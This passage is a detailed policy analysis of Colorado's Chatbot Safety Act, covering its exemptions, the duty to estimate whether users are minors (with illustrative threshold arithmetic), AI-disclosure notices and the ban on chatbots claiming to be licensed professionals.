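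A chatbot with fixed replies can easily meet those conditions, but the word "cannot" sets a high bar for one built on a language model, because a determined user may still get it to produce something forbidden despite its training and filters. If the attorney general read "cannot" strictly, few chatbots built on language models would qualify, even if they covered only mundane subjects.

The draft could also discourage companies from referring users to crisis lines. It would deny the exemption to a chatbot that can "engage in a dialogue or conversation" about suicide. A single message giving the number of a crisis line is probably not a dialogue, but a cautious company might decide that its appointment-booking chatbot is legally safer if it ignores a user's mention of suicide. The department could avoid this by stating that a crisis referral does not disqualify a chatbot from the exemption.

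#### Voice assistants

In February the exemption for voice assistants on consumer devices had no conditions. The House extended it to assistants that people activate by typing, and required that they be unable to generate sexually explicit material or maintain dialogue about suicide or self-harm. The Senate committee then replaced "maintain" with "encourage".

That change makes the exemption easier to get, since an assistant can now discuss suicide with a user and still qualify. The new wording is also odd because it refers to encouraging *dialogue*. Read literally, it would disqualify an assistant that encouraged a distressed person to talk about how they felt, which is often the kind thing to do. Senators presumably wanted to disqualify assistants that encourage self-harm.

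The exemption fits older assistants, which set timers and play music on command, better than newer ones built on language models. As with narrow-topic chatbots, the newer assistants may be unable to meet the "cannot" requirement.

#### Video games and theme parks

A chatbot that is a feature of a video game is exempt if it talks only about the game. Theme parks and similar attractions have an equivalent exemption. Under the August draft, a game character's dialogue could be about the gameplay, the story or how the game works, but the chatbot could not be the game's main or only component. A company that turned a companion app into a "dating game" would probably not qualify, because the chatbot would make up most of the game.

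Some games contain many smaller games, and the draft would let a distinct part of a larger game count as a game in itself. This could help a chatbot character qualify for the exemption if it discusses only its own part of the game. But a part that is only a chatbot might not be exempt just because it belongs to a larger game.

Unlike the exemptions for narrow-topic chatbots and voice assistants, the game exemption has no separate condition about sexual material. A romance between a player and a character could be part of the game's story, and so arguably "focused on the video game".

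#### Health care and education

The two health-care exemptions were not in the February bill but were in the House's April version. One exempts chatbots that health-care providers, insurers and their contractors use for services under HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law. The other exempts chatbots used by organisations subject to Colorado's Health Care Availability Act, a law on medical malpractice claims.

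These exemptions depend on who uses the chatbot. A hospital could give teenage patients a mental health chatbot without following the act, while a start-up selling the same software directly to families would normally have to comply. The hospital would still have duties under medical privacy and malpractice law, which is a reasonable ground for treating it differently, but those laws may not require the act's specific safeguards.

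The education exemption covers tools designed primarily for "specific and limited" teaching, administrative, accessibility or student support purposes in a school setting. Tools designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction do not qualify. The House had also required a tool to be "narrowly tailored", but the Senate committee removed those words. This gives a tutoring chatbot that covers every school subject a somewhat better claim to the exemption, although its purposes must still be specific and limited.

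### Chatbots inside other products

Legislators removed the exemption for embedded features and then brought it back in a narrower form. The February bill exempted any feature within another application, website or program that was not itself a conversational AI service. The exemption had no other limits, so a social network could have added a chatbot designed to act as a teenager's girlfriend, and the act would not have applied.

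The version the House passed on 21 April had no such exemption. It would have covered a chat window in a search engine or on Instagram, but probably not a writing aid in an email program, because a writing aid does not primarily simulate conversation.

On 5 May, two weeks after the House acted, the Senate committee adopted amendment L.019 without objection, restoring the exemption with two limits. An embedded chatbot would not be exempt if its design simulated emotional companionship or encouraged emotionally dependent interaction, or if it was a feature of a social media platform, as defined in existing Colorado law.

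The limit on companionship became law, since the August draft quotes it from the signed act. The evidence for the limit on social media is the committee's amendment. Floor amendments came later, so the limit's exact wording may differ in the signed act.

The committee's wording is also ambiguous in a way that could matter a great deal to search companies. It exempts a feature within another program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". If the quoted words describe the embedded chatbot, the exemption is circular, because it covers only features that the definition never included. If they describe the surrounding program, the exemption makes sense. It would then cover a chatbot inside a search engine, but OpenAI could not use it for ChatGPT's voice mode, because ChatGPT is itself a conversational artificial intelligence service.

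Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect, so they would probably apply the words to the surrounding program. But the same clause also excludes features of social media platforms, and that part describes the chatbot. An attorney general suing a search company would therefore have an argument, though not an especially strong one.

### When an embedded chatbot counts as a companion

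The companionship limit applies to both school tools and embedded features. It depends on what a chatbot is "designed" to do, so a company could say that it never intended its chatbot to be a companion. The August draft would let the department disregard such statements and consider how the chatbot works.

To decide whether a chatbot's design simulates companionship, the department would consider several factors, none of them decisive alone. These include whether users can give the chatbot a name, gender, avatar or invented history, and whether it remembers them and their past conversations. The department would also consider whether the chatbot offers simulated empathy and constant validation, and whether the company promoted sycophancy or failed to address it.

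Many general-purpose chatbots have some of these traits, such as remembering users' preferences, writing sympathetically and tending to agree too readily. If the department gave those traits a lot of weight, an ordinary assistant inside a search engine could lose its exemption. The reference to failing to address sycophancy also goes beyond the ordinary meaning of "designed", since a company can fail to fix a fault it never wanted. An operator could challenge that factor for exceeding the statute.

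When assessing emotional dependence, the department would look for features that increase emotional intensity from one session to the next or bring users back for reassurance. It would also ask whether the company has safeguards, such as prompts to seek support from real people, and whether they still work after a model update. It would consider whether the company tests these safeguards and promptly fixes weaknesses.

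Because of this, a search company that wanted to be sure of keeping the exemption would still have to do some of the safety testing expected of operators under the act. It could also lose the exemption without adding any new feature, if an update made the chatbot act more clingy and the company did nothing about it.

### How the definitions apply to seven products

The table applies the definitions to typical versions of some common kinds of product. A company needs only one exemption to be outside the act.

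| Product | Does the act apply? | Deciding words | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chatbot app, such as ChatGPT | Yes | "primarily simulates human conversation" | Whether a separate business edition is exempt |
| Companion app, such as Character.AI | Yes | "primarily simulates human conversation" | Very little, unless the company presents the app as a game |
| Chatbot inside a search engine | Probably not | "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program" | Whether memory and a sympathetic manner make it a companion, and which part of the product must not be a conversational AI service |
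| Chatbot inside a social network | Probably | "a feature of a social media platform" | The final wording of this limit, and whether a messaging app counts as social media |
| Voice assistant on a phone or speaker | Unclear if it uses a language model; probably not if it only follows commands | "cannot generate outputs" | How strictly to read "cannot", and what it means to "encourage" dialogue |
| Character in a video game | No, if it keeps to the game | "limited to dialogue focused on the video game" | Whether occasional lapses end the exemption, and whether a romance is part of the game |
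| School tutor | Probably not | "in a school setting" | Whether use at home counts, and whether the tutor's purposes are limited enough |

The same language model can appear in several of these rows. Google offers Gemini as a separate app, as part of its search engine and as an assistant on phones. The act applies to the app, probably does not apply to the search feature, and may or may not apply to the phone assistant. A teenager could type the same message into all three and have the act's protections in some but not others, without noticing any difference between them.

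The law is also less clear about tutor apps that parents buy for home use than about those that schools provide. The phrase "in a school setting" suggests that the school exemption would not apply to home use. A company might claim the exemption for narrow topics, but that claim would be hard to support for an app that teaches every subject.

### Whether the exemptions are too wide

The exemptions attracted attention soon after the governor signed the bill. In June, Fox and Shah (2026) published an article titled *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*. In July, three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's lives online, urged the department to use its rules to close some of the "loopholes in the legislative text" of the chatbot act and the law on automated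 decisions.

The main objection is that the law exempts products with very large numbers of users. People who have never downloaded a chatbot app encounter chatbots in search engines and on their phones, and searching for information is the most common use of chatbots that American teenagers report. Transformer had already counted the exemption for embedded features among the provisions that favoured companies.

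A chatbot can also become someone's confidant without being designed as a companion. ChatGPT became one for Austin Gordon, according to his mother. If the same thing happened with a chatbot in a search engine, the companionship limit might not help, because it depends on how the company designed the chatbot rather than how one user came to relate to it.

The argument for exemptions is that the definition is broad. Without them, a shop whose chatbot handles returns would have to estimate its customers' ages, which could mean collecting more data about them, and report to the attorney general each year on suicide referrals. That burden would be out of proportion to the danger. Tobey and colleagues found that all of the twelve states except Hawaii exempt business chatbots or others with narrow functions. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, warned more generally in its *Comments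 for the Record on Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026) that definitions inconsistent with existing law could lead to "overbroad restrictions on technology and innovation".

This argument is persuasive for chatbots that handle returns, book appointments or serve as internal office tools. It is much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot built into a search engine, which can hold almost any conversation that ChatGPT can. Its operator is also likely to be a large company that already runs safety systems on its other products.

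An exemption removes both the duty to estimate users' ages and the duty to respond to suicidal messages, though the legislature could have treated them separately. Estimating ages is expensive and intrusive, which is a good reason to spare low-risk tools from it. Replying to a suicidal message with a crisis line's number costs little, and the legislature could have required it of every chatbot that can understand the message. Only the legislature can restore one of the duties for an exempt product, because the department cannot do so by rule.

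## How a company must judge whether a user is under 18

Even where no exemption applies, most of the Chatbot Safety Act's protections for children depend on what the company knows about the user's age. If a company uses an acceptable method to judge age and still mistakes a 13-year-old for an adult, the child generally gets only the protections that adults get. The act therefore must define what counts as knowing a user's age and how hard a company must try to find out.

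### What counts as knowledge

The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) quotes the main provisions. An operator must use "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods" to estimate the ages of account holders or users. If the operator estimates that a minor is under 18, the act treats the operator as knowing the minor's age. The operator also must not "willfully disregard clear and convincing information" that someone is a minor.

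Because the act treats an estimate as knowledge, a company whose software estimates a user's age at 15 cannot excuse itself by saying that this was only a guess. But the act does not specify how confident an estimate must be. If software returns a range of 16 to 20, or a 55% chance that the user is under 18, the company must decide whether to treat the user as under 18.

"Clear and convincing" is a standard of proof from American courts that requires something to be highly probable. It is stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than "beyond reasonable doubt". One mention of homework would not meet it, since parents and teachers also write about homework. If a user repeatedly gave her age as 14 and described her eighth-grade classes, that would probably be enough, unless other evidence suggested she was an adult.

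The wording leaves two smaller points unclear. "Account holders or users" could suggest that a company may choose which group to check, but the official summary from the Colorado General Assembly lists both groups. It is also a little unclear when the duty to estimate ages begins. In the House's version, the starting date of 1 January 2027 came after the sentence on estimating ages and applied only to the duties that followed. The final fiscal note (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) gives 1 January for all the requirements, and companies will probably rely on that date.

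### How the standard changed

Under the introduced bill, the protections for minors applied when a company knew or had "reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. A company that never looked for evidence of age would seldom have met that condition.

On 26 March, the House committee added a duty for operators to estimate ages by commercially reasonable methods. On 20 April, the House adopted Camacho's amendment L.006. The amendment added "generally accepted methods" as an alternative and let operators "estimate or obtain" an age. It also appears to have extended the duty from account holders to other users.

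Under the House's version, the protections still applied only if a company knew or was reasonably certain that a user was under 18. A company could have estimated that a user was 16 and then argued that it was not reasonably certain. A Senate amendment, also published by the Colorado General Assembly, removed "reasonable certainty", made the estimate count as knowledge and added the ban on wilful disregard. The amendment's wording matches the act as the attorney general's office quotes it.

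The same amendment removed the words "or obtain", which could have covered asking a user for a passport. Estimating an age means inferring it from a face or a pattern of behaviour, so the deletion gives some support to companies that say the act does not require identity checks.

### How the main methods work

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the user enters a birth date or ticks a box. It costs almost nothing and collects little data, but a child can enter a false birth year. A claim to be under 18 is more reliable than a claim to be an adult, because adults have little reason to pose as children, while a child who wants unrestricted access has a good reason to lie.

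Behavioural prediction uses evidence a company already has. Engineers train a model on accounts whose owners' ages they know, and the model learns which patterns are more common among minors. It then scores how likely other accounts are to belong to minors. The FPF's *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) calls this "age inference" and lists activity within a service, financial transactions and the age of an email address as possible evidence. A chatbot company also has its users' conversations as evidence. The method works poorly for a new user with no history, and it can mistake a teacher, or a novelist writing about teenagers, for a child.

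Facial estimation starts with a selfie or short video. Software finds the face, and a model trained on pictures of people of known ages estimates the person's age. A separate check is meant to confirm that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. The software does not need to identify the person, though the company or its contractor still handles an image of their face. Errors matter most near the legal boundary, because a system that is off by two years can mistake a 17-year-old for an adult but is unlikely to mistake an eight-year-old for one.

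Identity documents give an actual birth date. A typical system reads the document and uses facial recognition to compare its photograph with a live picture of the user. This is usually the most accurate method for people who have a document, but also the most intrusive, and some adults have no suitable document. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof can reduce the intrusion. A trusted body, such as a licensing agency, issues a digital credential containing the birth date. The user's phone then proves to the chatbot company that the user is at least 18, without revealing the birth date or the user's name.

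Finally, a phone's operating system or app store can send an age range to an app. Colorado passed a separate law on these signals in 2026, the Digital Age Assurance Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-051* requires an app to ask for the signal when a user first launches it or creates an account. The law then treats the app as knowing the user's age range wherever that person uses the service, including on a website. The operating system may send only the minimum information necessary, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-051*. Users don't have to prove their age to every app, but a mistake on the device can affect every app that relies on the signal. For example, a child using a parent's tablet may look like an adult to all of them.

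### What large chatbot companies use

The largest companies mostly combine these methods. OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and patterns of use. Adults wrongly placed in the under-18 version can prove their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company.

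Google began using a similar model for American accounts in 2025, based on evidence such as a person's searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch. Adults mistaken for minors can correct the error with an identity document or a selfie. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025 and introduced its own age model alongside outside checking services. In each case, the more intrusive checks fall mainly on people whom the software takes for minors, so most adults never have to show a document.

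Accuracy figures for one product are a poor guide to another, because accuracy depends on the users, the camera and the age limit. In preliminary results from an Australian government trial in June 2025, facial estimation came within 18 months of a person's true age in 85% of cases. That is good enough to distinguish most 12-year-olds from most 25-year-olds, but much less useful for distinguishing 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, which Colorado's law also requires companies to do.

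### What moving the threshold does

An average error in years does not show how many children a system would miss. For that, a company needs to know what share of minors the system flags, what share of adults it flags by mistake, and how many of its users are minors.

This example uses invented figures. A company has 1,000 users, of whom 150 are minors and 850 are adults. Its method flags 80% of the minors and 10% of the adults as under 18, so it finds 120 minors, misses 30 and wrongly flags 85 adults. About 41% of the 205 people flagged are adults, even though the method is right about 90% of adults, because the company has far more adult users than minors.

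The company can change these results without improving the software. Most systems produce a score, and the company chooses the score at which it treats someone as a minor. The table continues the example with two other thresholds, again using invented rates:

| Threshold | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
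| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict: flags only strong evidence of youth | 60% | 4% | 90 | 60 | 34 | 27% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 120 | 30 | 85 | 41% |
| Cautious: flags weaker evidence too | 90% | 20% | 135 | 15 | 170 | 56% |

The middle threshold finds 30 more minors than the strict one and flags 51 more adults, or fewer than two adults for each extra minor. The cautious threshold finds only 15 more minors than the middle one and flags another 85 adults, or nearly six for each extra minor. The last few minors are the hardest to find because their accounts look most like those of adults.

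The results also depend on how many users are minors. If only 50 of the 1,000 users were minors, software set to the middle threshold would flag 40 of them along with 95 adults, so about 70% of those flagged would be adults. An app for office workers could therefore be wrong about a larger share of the users it flags than a companion app popular with teenagers, even if both used the same software.

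A second check can correct some mistakes. Suppose all 205 people flagged at the middle threshold take a selfie check that clears 80% of the adults but also wrongly clears 10% of the minors. Only 17 adults would remain restricted, but the check would clear 12 minors, bringing the total number of minors missed to 42. It would also require all 205 people to submit a picture of their face.

The act does not specify which of these thresholds a company must use. Failing to identify a child is not in itself a violation if the company used an acceptable method and did not disregard clear evidence. The act also does not penalise a company for treating an adult as a minor. Legal caution should therefore lead companies to flag more people as minors, but the risk of annoying paying adults gives them a reason to flag fewer.

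### What draft Rule 9 would require

The attorney general's office tried to define these duties more precisely in Rule 9 of its August draft. A later draft may have changed the rule's wording and probably changed its number. In the Colorado Department of Law's statement of purpose, the office explained that it wanted to leave operators flexibility because the technology is changing quickly, while ensuring that their methods estimate ages accurately.

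Under the Colorado Department of Law's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026), an acceptable method must be "reasonably effective" at identifying minors and perform consistently. The operator must test it and have figures showing that its accuracy is in line with industry standards. The draft does not set a minimum accuracy rate. Tying the requirement to industry standards lets it rise as the technology improves, but if most companies' systems miss many children, a new system could miss just as many and still comply.

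An operator could not rely solely on a user's stated age, a clause in its terms of use banning minors, or a payment method that minors can also use. It would have to use the device and app-store signals it receives under other laws, but could not wilfully disregard reliable evidence that they were wrong. If a tablet's signal indicated an adult but the user kept talking about being in seventh grade, the operator would have to reconsider the user's age. It would also need a way to receive reports that a user was a minor, and reasonably effective measures to detect false information.

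Operators would have to reassess their estimate of a user's age as new evidence arrived, including evidence from conversations, parental controls and payments. Reassessment suits chatbots because a user may reveal their age only after weeks of talking.

The draft names four generally accepted methods, and the list is not exhaustive:

- a system that meets ISO/IEC 27566, an international standard for age checks
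- a cryptographic technique such as a zero-knowledge proof
- a scan of a government identity document matched to a live picture
- an assessment of the online history connected with a verified email address

The list does not include estimating a user's age from a selfie alone, although a system that does this might qualify under the international standard or as commercially reasonable. To judge whether a method is commercially reasonable, the department would consider the operator's size and resources, and the cost and effectiveness of the available methods. A small start-up might therefore be able to use a cheaper method than Google.

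Under the draft, a company could not use an inconclusive result as a reason to decide that a user is an adult. The draft does not require the company to treat that user as a minor, but a cautious operator would try another method or apply its settings for minors in the meantime.

### When a company has wilfully disregarded a user's age

Under the August draft, the department would consider whether the operator ignored its own system's estimate of the user's age, the age the user stated, account settings or purchases. It would also consider whether the operator failed to act on complaints from parents or reports from users and the police. The department would also look at design choices that encourage false answers, such as a form that automatically fills in an adult's birth date.

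The most distinctive factor is what users say in conversation. The department would ask whether the operator failed to act when a user directly stated that they were a minor, repeatedly talked about high school, mentioned activities specific to under-18s, or consistently described parent-child relationships as the child. The draft lists this factor twice, evidently by mistake. If a company's model uses the word "school" to personalise its replies, the company would find it hard to argue that it could not have used the same word to estimate the user's age.

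Rule 9 also includes factors from a rule under the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general law on personal data. A 2024 amendment to that law placed heightened duties on platforms that know, or wilfully disregard, that a user is a minor, according to *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a Georgetown University report. Under the privacy rule, the attorney general considers all the circumstances and no factor is decisive, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Proposed Amendments to CPA Rules* (2025).

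The privacy rule expressly does not require companies to set up an age-verification system, whereas the Chatbot Safety Act requires them to estimate ages. The Act's ban on wilful disregard is also narrower in one respect, because it covers only information that is "clear and convincing".

Under the August draft, one factor the department would consider is whether an operator "failed to ascertain or verify" a user's age. An operator could reasonably argue that this factor goes beyond the statute, because every company that misses a child has failed to ascertain that child's age, but it may have had no clear information to disregard. The department does not need this factor to pursue a company that never tried to determine a user's age, because such a company would already have broken the duty to estimate it.

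### The objections over privacy and access

NetChoice, the internet companies' trade association, asked the department to let companies comply through self-declaration and other signals, unless they wilfully disregarded evidence to the contrary. Its *Comments for the Record on Colorado’s Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026) opposed requiring document uploads, face scans or identity checks. It argued that aggressive age checks make companies collect more sensitive data about minors and burden adults' and minors' access to lawful speech. It also cited court rulings against age-verification laws in other states. The Chamber of Progress had raised a similar privacy concern about Hawaii's bill.

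The privacy objection is strongest against identity documents and weakest against using information a company already has. Rule 9 partly reflects this difference. An operator could not make a government document the only way to prove an age, could collect only the data it needed for the check, and could not use that data for other purposes except as the law required. It should delete the data after the minimum time needed for compliance. However, predicting age from behaviour also reduces privacy, because to keep reassessing ages a company must keep analysing what people write, including what adults confide in a chatbot about their health or marriage.

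EPIC and its allies accept age checks but want tighter limits on them. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026) argued that the risk depends on the product as well as the method, because two companies can run the same kind of check but store very different amounts of data. The groups wanted the department to approve only tools that collect and disclose no more than is "strictly necessary", and to favour those that work on the user's own device or let people prove their age once for many services.

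EPIC suggested a formal approval process modelled on the federal one for checking that a parent has consented to the collection of a young child's data. FPF warned that under the federal process, regulators have been slow to approve new methods, and most companies are too worried about liability to use unapproved ones, even though they are allowed to. FPF preferred flexible standards and cited two proposals as models. California's would set criteria and give examples, while New York's would judge methods mainly by their accuracy. The August draft is closer to California's approach, but worries about liability may still lead cautious companies to choose the methods it lists as examples.

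The strength of the objection about access depends on what happens to an adult wrongly flagged as a minor. The act does not ban minors from chatbots. An adult in the under-18 version should mainly lose sexual and romantic content and gain some notices and account controls, which is a modest burden if the mistake is easy to correct. But a company may exclude minors from a service, as Character.AI did with open-ended chats. An adult who has no identity document, or is unwilling to send a selfie, could then lose access completely.

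### Whether the standard rewards not knowing

The opposite complaint is that a company can avoid its duties towards children by failing to recognise that they are children. This complaint, which resembles Jai Jaisimha's about the early state bills, applied directly to Colorado's February text. It is weaker against the signed act, which requires companies to look for minors and does not let them ignore clear evidence or dismiss their own age estimates.

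Companies would still have some incentive to choose a threshold that misses more minors. In the illustrative example, a company that chose the strict threshold would miss 60 minors and owe none of them the special protections, provided that the method was acceptable and nothing else revealed their ages. The cautious threshold would miss only 15, but it would give the company 45 more known minors to protect and 136 more adults with a reason to complain. The draft's testing requirement would help only if the department examined how many minors a system missed. A single figure for overall accuracy could hide the difference, because the strict threshold classifies about 91% of users correctly and the cautious one about 82%, even though the strict one misses four times as many minors.

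Legislators could have avoided much of this by extending more of the protections to everyone, as they did with the suicide protocol. A company can refer a user to a crisis line without knowing the user's age. Extending the limits on sexual content to adults would be harder to justify, since they would lose material they may lawfully choose. Discouraging users from seeing friends and family is rarely good for adults either, and banning it for all ages would have protected the children whom age checks miss.

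## Telling users that they are talking to a machine and not to a professional

Under the act, an operator must tell users of all ages that the chatbot is AI, and must not present its output to any of them as the work of a doctor, therapist, lawyer or dietitian. Minors get their own version of the AI notice.

### The notice for every user

The notice must appear at the start of a user's first interaction each day, at least once every three hours during a continuous interaction, and whenever the user asks whether the chatbot is AI. A company can keep the notice on the screen instead of repeating it every three hours. Draft Rule 10, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), restates these requirements and specifies that a day means a calendar day.

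The February bill, as published by the Colorado General Assembly, required the general notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot was human. OpenAI could have argued that nobody who opens ChatGPT thinks it is human, and shown no notice. The version that the House amended on 20 April, also published by the General Assembly, dropped this condition. The attorney general therefore does not have to prove what users would have believed, although many people will see a notice about something they already know.

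Ordinary software can display a label or a timed message regardless of what the language model is writing. Answering truthfully when a user asks whether the chatbot is human is harder, because the company has to recognise the question. A user may type "u a bot?" or ask a character halfway through a story whether it is real, and a model playing a human may stay in character. The company can train or instruct the model to answer truthfully, or run a separate filter that detects the question and displays a fixed notice. The duty has no exception for role-play, so a chatbot playing a sea captain must still say it is AI if the user asks.

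Under the August draft, a permanent notice must stay in view without scrolling or clicking, be distinct from the conversation, and have lettering at least as large as the largest other text on the interface. Read literally, the size requirement would mean a headline-sized notice on any phone app with a large heading, so some companies would probably shrink their headings. Rule 3 of the draft also requires notices to be in plain language, work on small screens, be accessible to people with disabilities, and take account of the user's vulnerabilities. A notice that suits an adult might therefore need simpler wording for a nine-year-old.

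### The notice for minors

For users it knows to be minors, an operator must disclose that they are interacting with AI that is "artificially generated and not human". The House's version set out three permitted forms:

- a persistent visible disclaimer, for a product with a screen
- an intermittent audio disclaimer, for a product without one
- a notice at the beginning of each interaction and at least every three hours in a continuous one

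The August draft cites the signed act's provisions on minors' notices by the same subsection numbers, so this structure probably survived the Senate.

The House's version also required the operator to answer when a minor asked. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff summarise the enacted duty differently, as disclosing "persistently, repetitively, or responsively", which could mean that answering on request is enough. The February bill would have allowed this, so a company could have told children nothing until they asked. The summary is probably imprecise, though, since the draft rule requires audio products to give the notice both at intervals and on request.

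The statute joins the three forms with "or", so an app with a screen could apparently choose the third and show a 13-year-old no permanent label. The child would then get little more than an adult does, with a notice at the start of every interaction instead of only the first each day. Draft Rule 10 has detailed requirements for the first two forms and none for the third. This suggests that the department expects a permanent label wherever there is a screen, but the statute does not clearly require one.

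Audio notices are for products such as talking toys, unless an exemption applies. The draft requires the notice to be in the same language as the conversation and louder than it. The volume requirement would stop companies from making the notice too quiet to hear clearly, though a loud notice could be disruptive in a child's bedroom at night. The draft sets no fixed interval, but the notice must recur often enough to keep the user aware that the voice is AI.

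### One evening's conversation

Suppose a user talks to a companion app from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m., and the app uses timed notices instead of a permanent label. At 9 p.m. the user asks whether the chatbot is a person. At 10 p.m., after a 20-minute break, the user opens a different character.

| Time | Event | Adult | Minor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 p.m. | First conversation of the day | Notice | Notice |
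| 9 p.m. | User asks whether the chatbot is a person | Notice | Notice |
| 10 p.m. | User returns and opens another character | None | Possibly a notice, if this is a new interaction |
| 11 p.m. | Three hours since the opening notice | Arguably none, because the 9 p.m. answer counts | The same |
| Midnight | Three hours since the 9 p.m. answer, and a new calendar day | Notice | Notice |
| 1 a.m. | Conversation ends | None | None |

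The break does not restart the three-hour clock. The draft defines a continuous interaction as one that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses", and such an interaction can span several conversations or characters. Otherwise a company could reset the clock each time a user switched characters. The draft does not specify how long a temporary pause can last.

A cautious company would also show a notice at 11 p.m. instead of relying on the chatbot's answer at 9 p.m. Even then, an adult would see only four notices in five hours, among possibly hundreds of messages. If the company used a permanent label, it would have to add only the 9 p.m. answer.

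### Claims to be a doctor, therapist or lawyer

A user can know that a chatbot is AI and still believe that its advice is as good as a doctor's. The act deals with this separately. An operator may not use "any term, letter, or phrase" in a chatbot's advertising, interface or outputs stating that the output comes from a licensed professional, is endorsed by a professional or is equivalent to a professional's services. The word "letter" presumably covers abbreviations such as "MD" after a character's name.

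The ban covers licensed health-care and legal professionals, qualified dietitians, and licensed, certified or registered mental health professionals. The February list had accountants and certified financial planners instead of dietitians, and did not name mental health professionals separately. The ban therefore does not cover a chatbot that calls itself an accountant, though Colorado's general law against deceptive trade practices might still apply. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado's list extends to professions beyond mental health, and see such provisions as a sign of growing concern that people may trust AI too much when it seems to offer professional advice.

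In February, the ban covered wording that "indicates or implies" a professional source. The House replaced this with "states", and the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the signed act uses "stating". The change could matter a great deal for companion apps. A character who has a white coat and a consulting room and talks about "my other patients" implies that he is a doctor without stating it. The final wording may not cover him, although the earlier wording would have.

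The House narrowed the ban further by requiring that the operator act "knowingly or recklessly". The official summary and the August draft describe the ban without this condition, but neither suggests that the Senate removed it. In American law, acting recklessly usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. A single false claim that a model produced despite sensible precautions would probably not count as reckless, but a company would have a much weaker defence if it knew its users were creating hundreds of "licensed therapist" characters and did nothing.

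Draft Rule 12 is mainly about such precautions. The department would consider whether the operator had controls reasonably designed to prevent two things:

- character names with words such as "therapist", "psychologist", "doctor" or "lawyer", where the name would probably mislead a reasonable user
- outputs that would lead a reasonable user to believe that they came from a professional or were equivalent to a professional's services

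It would also consider whether the company's advertising gave consumers that belief.

The draft's test is what a reasonable user would believe. People form beliefs from implications as well as statements, so the test brings back some of what the legislature removed. A company could object that the department is enforcing the February wording. The department's best answer is that the controls are evidence of recklessness and that a title such as "Dr" is itself a statement, though this answer works better for names than for the man in the white coat.

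The draft also uses the reasonable user to deal with role-play. The Colorado Department of Law explains in its *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* that it tried to distinguish false representation from role-playing and fictional scenarios that involve licensed professionals, though Rule 12 itself never mentions role-play. A user who writes a hospital drama with a chatbot as the surgeon is unlikely to think that a surgeon is replying, so the character is allowed. A character called "Therapist" who listens to the same lonely person every night is much harder to classify, because users may differ on whether the conversation is a game or treatment. The draft does not say whether a reasonable user of 13 counts as more easily misled than an adult, which is a serious gap for apps popular with teenagers.

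The ban does not stop a chatbot from behaving like a therapist, which it can do without claiming a qualification. Austin Gordon's mother alleges that ChatGPT became his "unlicensed therapist" through long use.

### Whether reminders work

The case for telling users that they are talking to an AI is strongest when they don't already know, because the notice can then change their behaviour considerably. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. Purchases were almost 80% lower when the chatbot disclosed what it was at the start of the call than when it did not. But these calls were unsolicited, and people who download a companion app have usually chosen to talk to an AI.

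Knowing that a chatbot is a machine may do little to prevent an emotional response. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, had 98 people talk online with what they believed was either a person or a chatbot. A human wrote the replies in both cases, so only the belief differed. Participants who talked about their feelings benefited about equally in both groups. The experiment involved one short conversation and measured benefits, not dependence, so it is only indirect evidence about a teenager who has used an app for months.

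The evidence on long-term users is closer to the legislators' concern but less rigorous. In *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues analysed 582 posts from an online forum for users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users had become emotionally dependent on it, and some of these felt that it had needs they must attend to. People posting on a forum about an AI product almost certainly knew that it was one, so the study shows that people can become dependent on a chatbot while knowing that it is a machine. It cannot show how common such dependence is, because the researchers chose posts relevant to mental health.

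None of these studies tested a notice that reappears every three hours, or compared children who saw a permanent label with children who did not. Most likely, Colorado's notices will help people who are confused, perhaps including young children and people listening to a realistic voice, but will do little to weaken an attachment that has already formed. A permanent label also remains accurate if the model starts producing claims that it is human. The act separately treats such claims as a form of simulated emotional dependence when the user is a minor.

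Laestadius and one of her co-authors, Celeste Campos-Castillo, have since argued that mandatory reminders could also do harm by distressing isolated users. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they have nobody else may take the message that it is not human mostly as a reminder that they are alone. The timing could be particularly bad if the three-hour reminder appeared while the user was describing thoughts of suicide. The concern is plausible, but the argument doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

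The act gives companies some ways to reduce that risk. Three hours is the longest permitted gap between notices, so a company can show one early, during a lull in the conversation. It can also use a permanent label, which never interrupts. It could also suggest contacting a friend or relative, although that might upset users for the same reason.

Companies could test which approach works, but draft Rule 10 gives only some of them a reason to do so. The department would judge whether the intervals between audio notices are reasonable partly by considering whether the operator had tested users' understanding that they were talking to AI, and whether the notice "supports safer decision-making". It would also consider whether notices came at meaningful points and whether the company changed them after tests and product updates. These factors apply only to audio notices for minors. For apps with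 screens, which most teenagers use, Rule 10 specifies the size of the lettering but does not address whether the notice has any effect. The rule also does not call for any operator to check whether reminders upset people, though a company could easily include that question in the same tests.

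## Limits on sexual content, emotional dependence and rewards for minors

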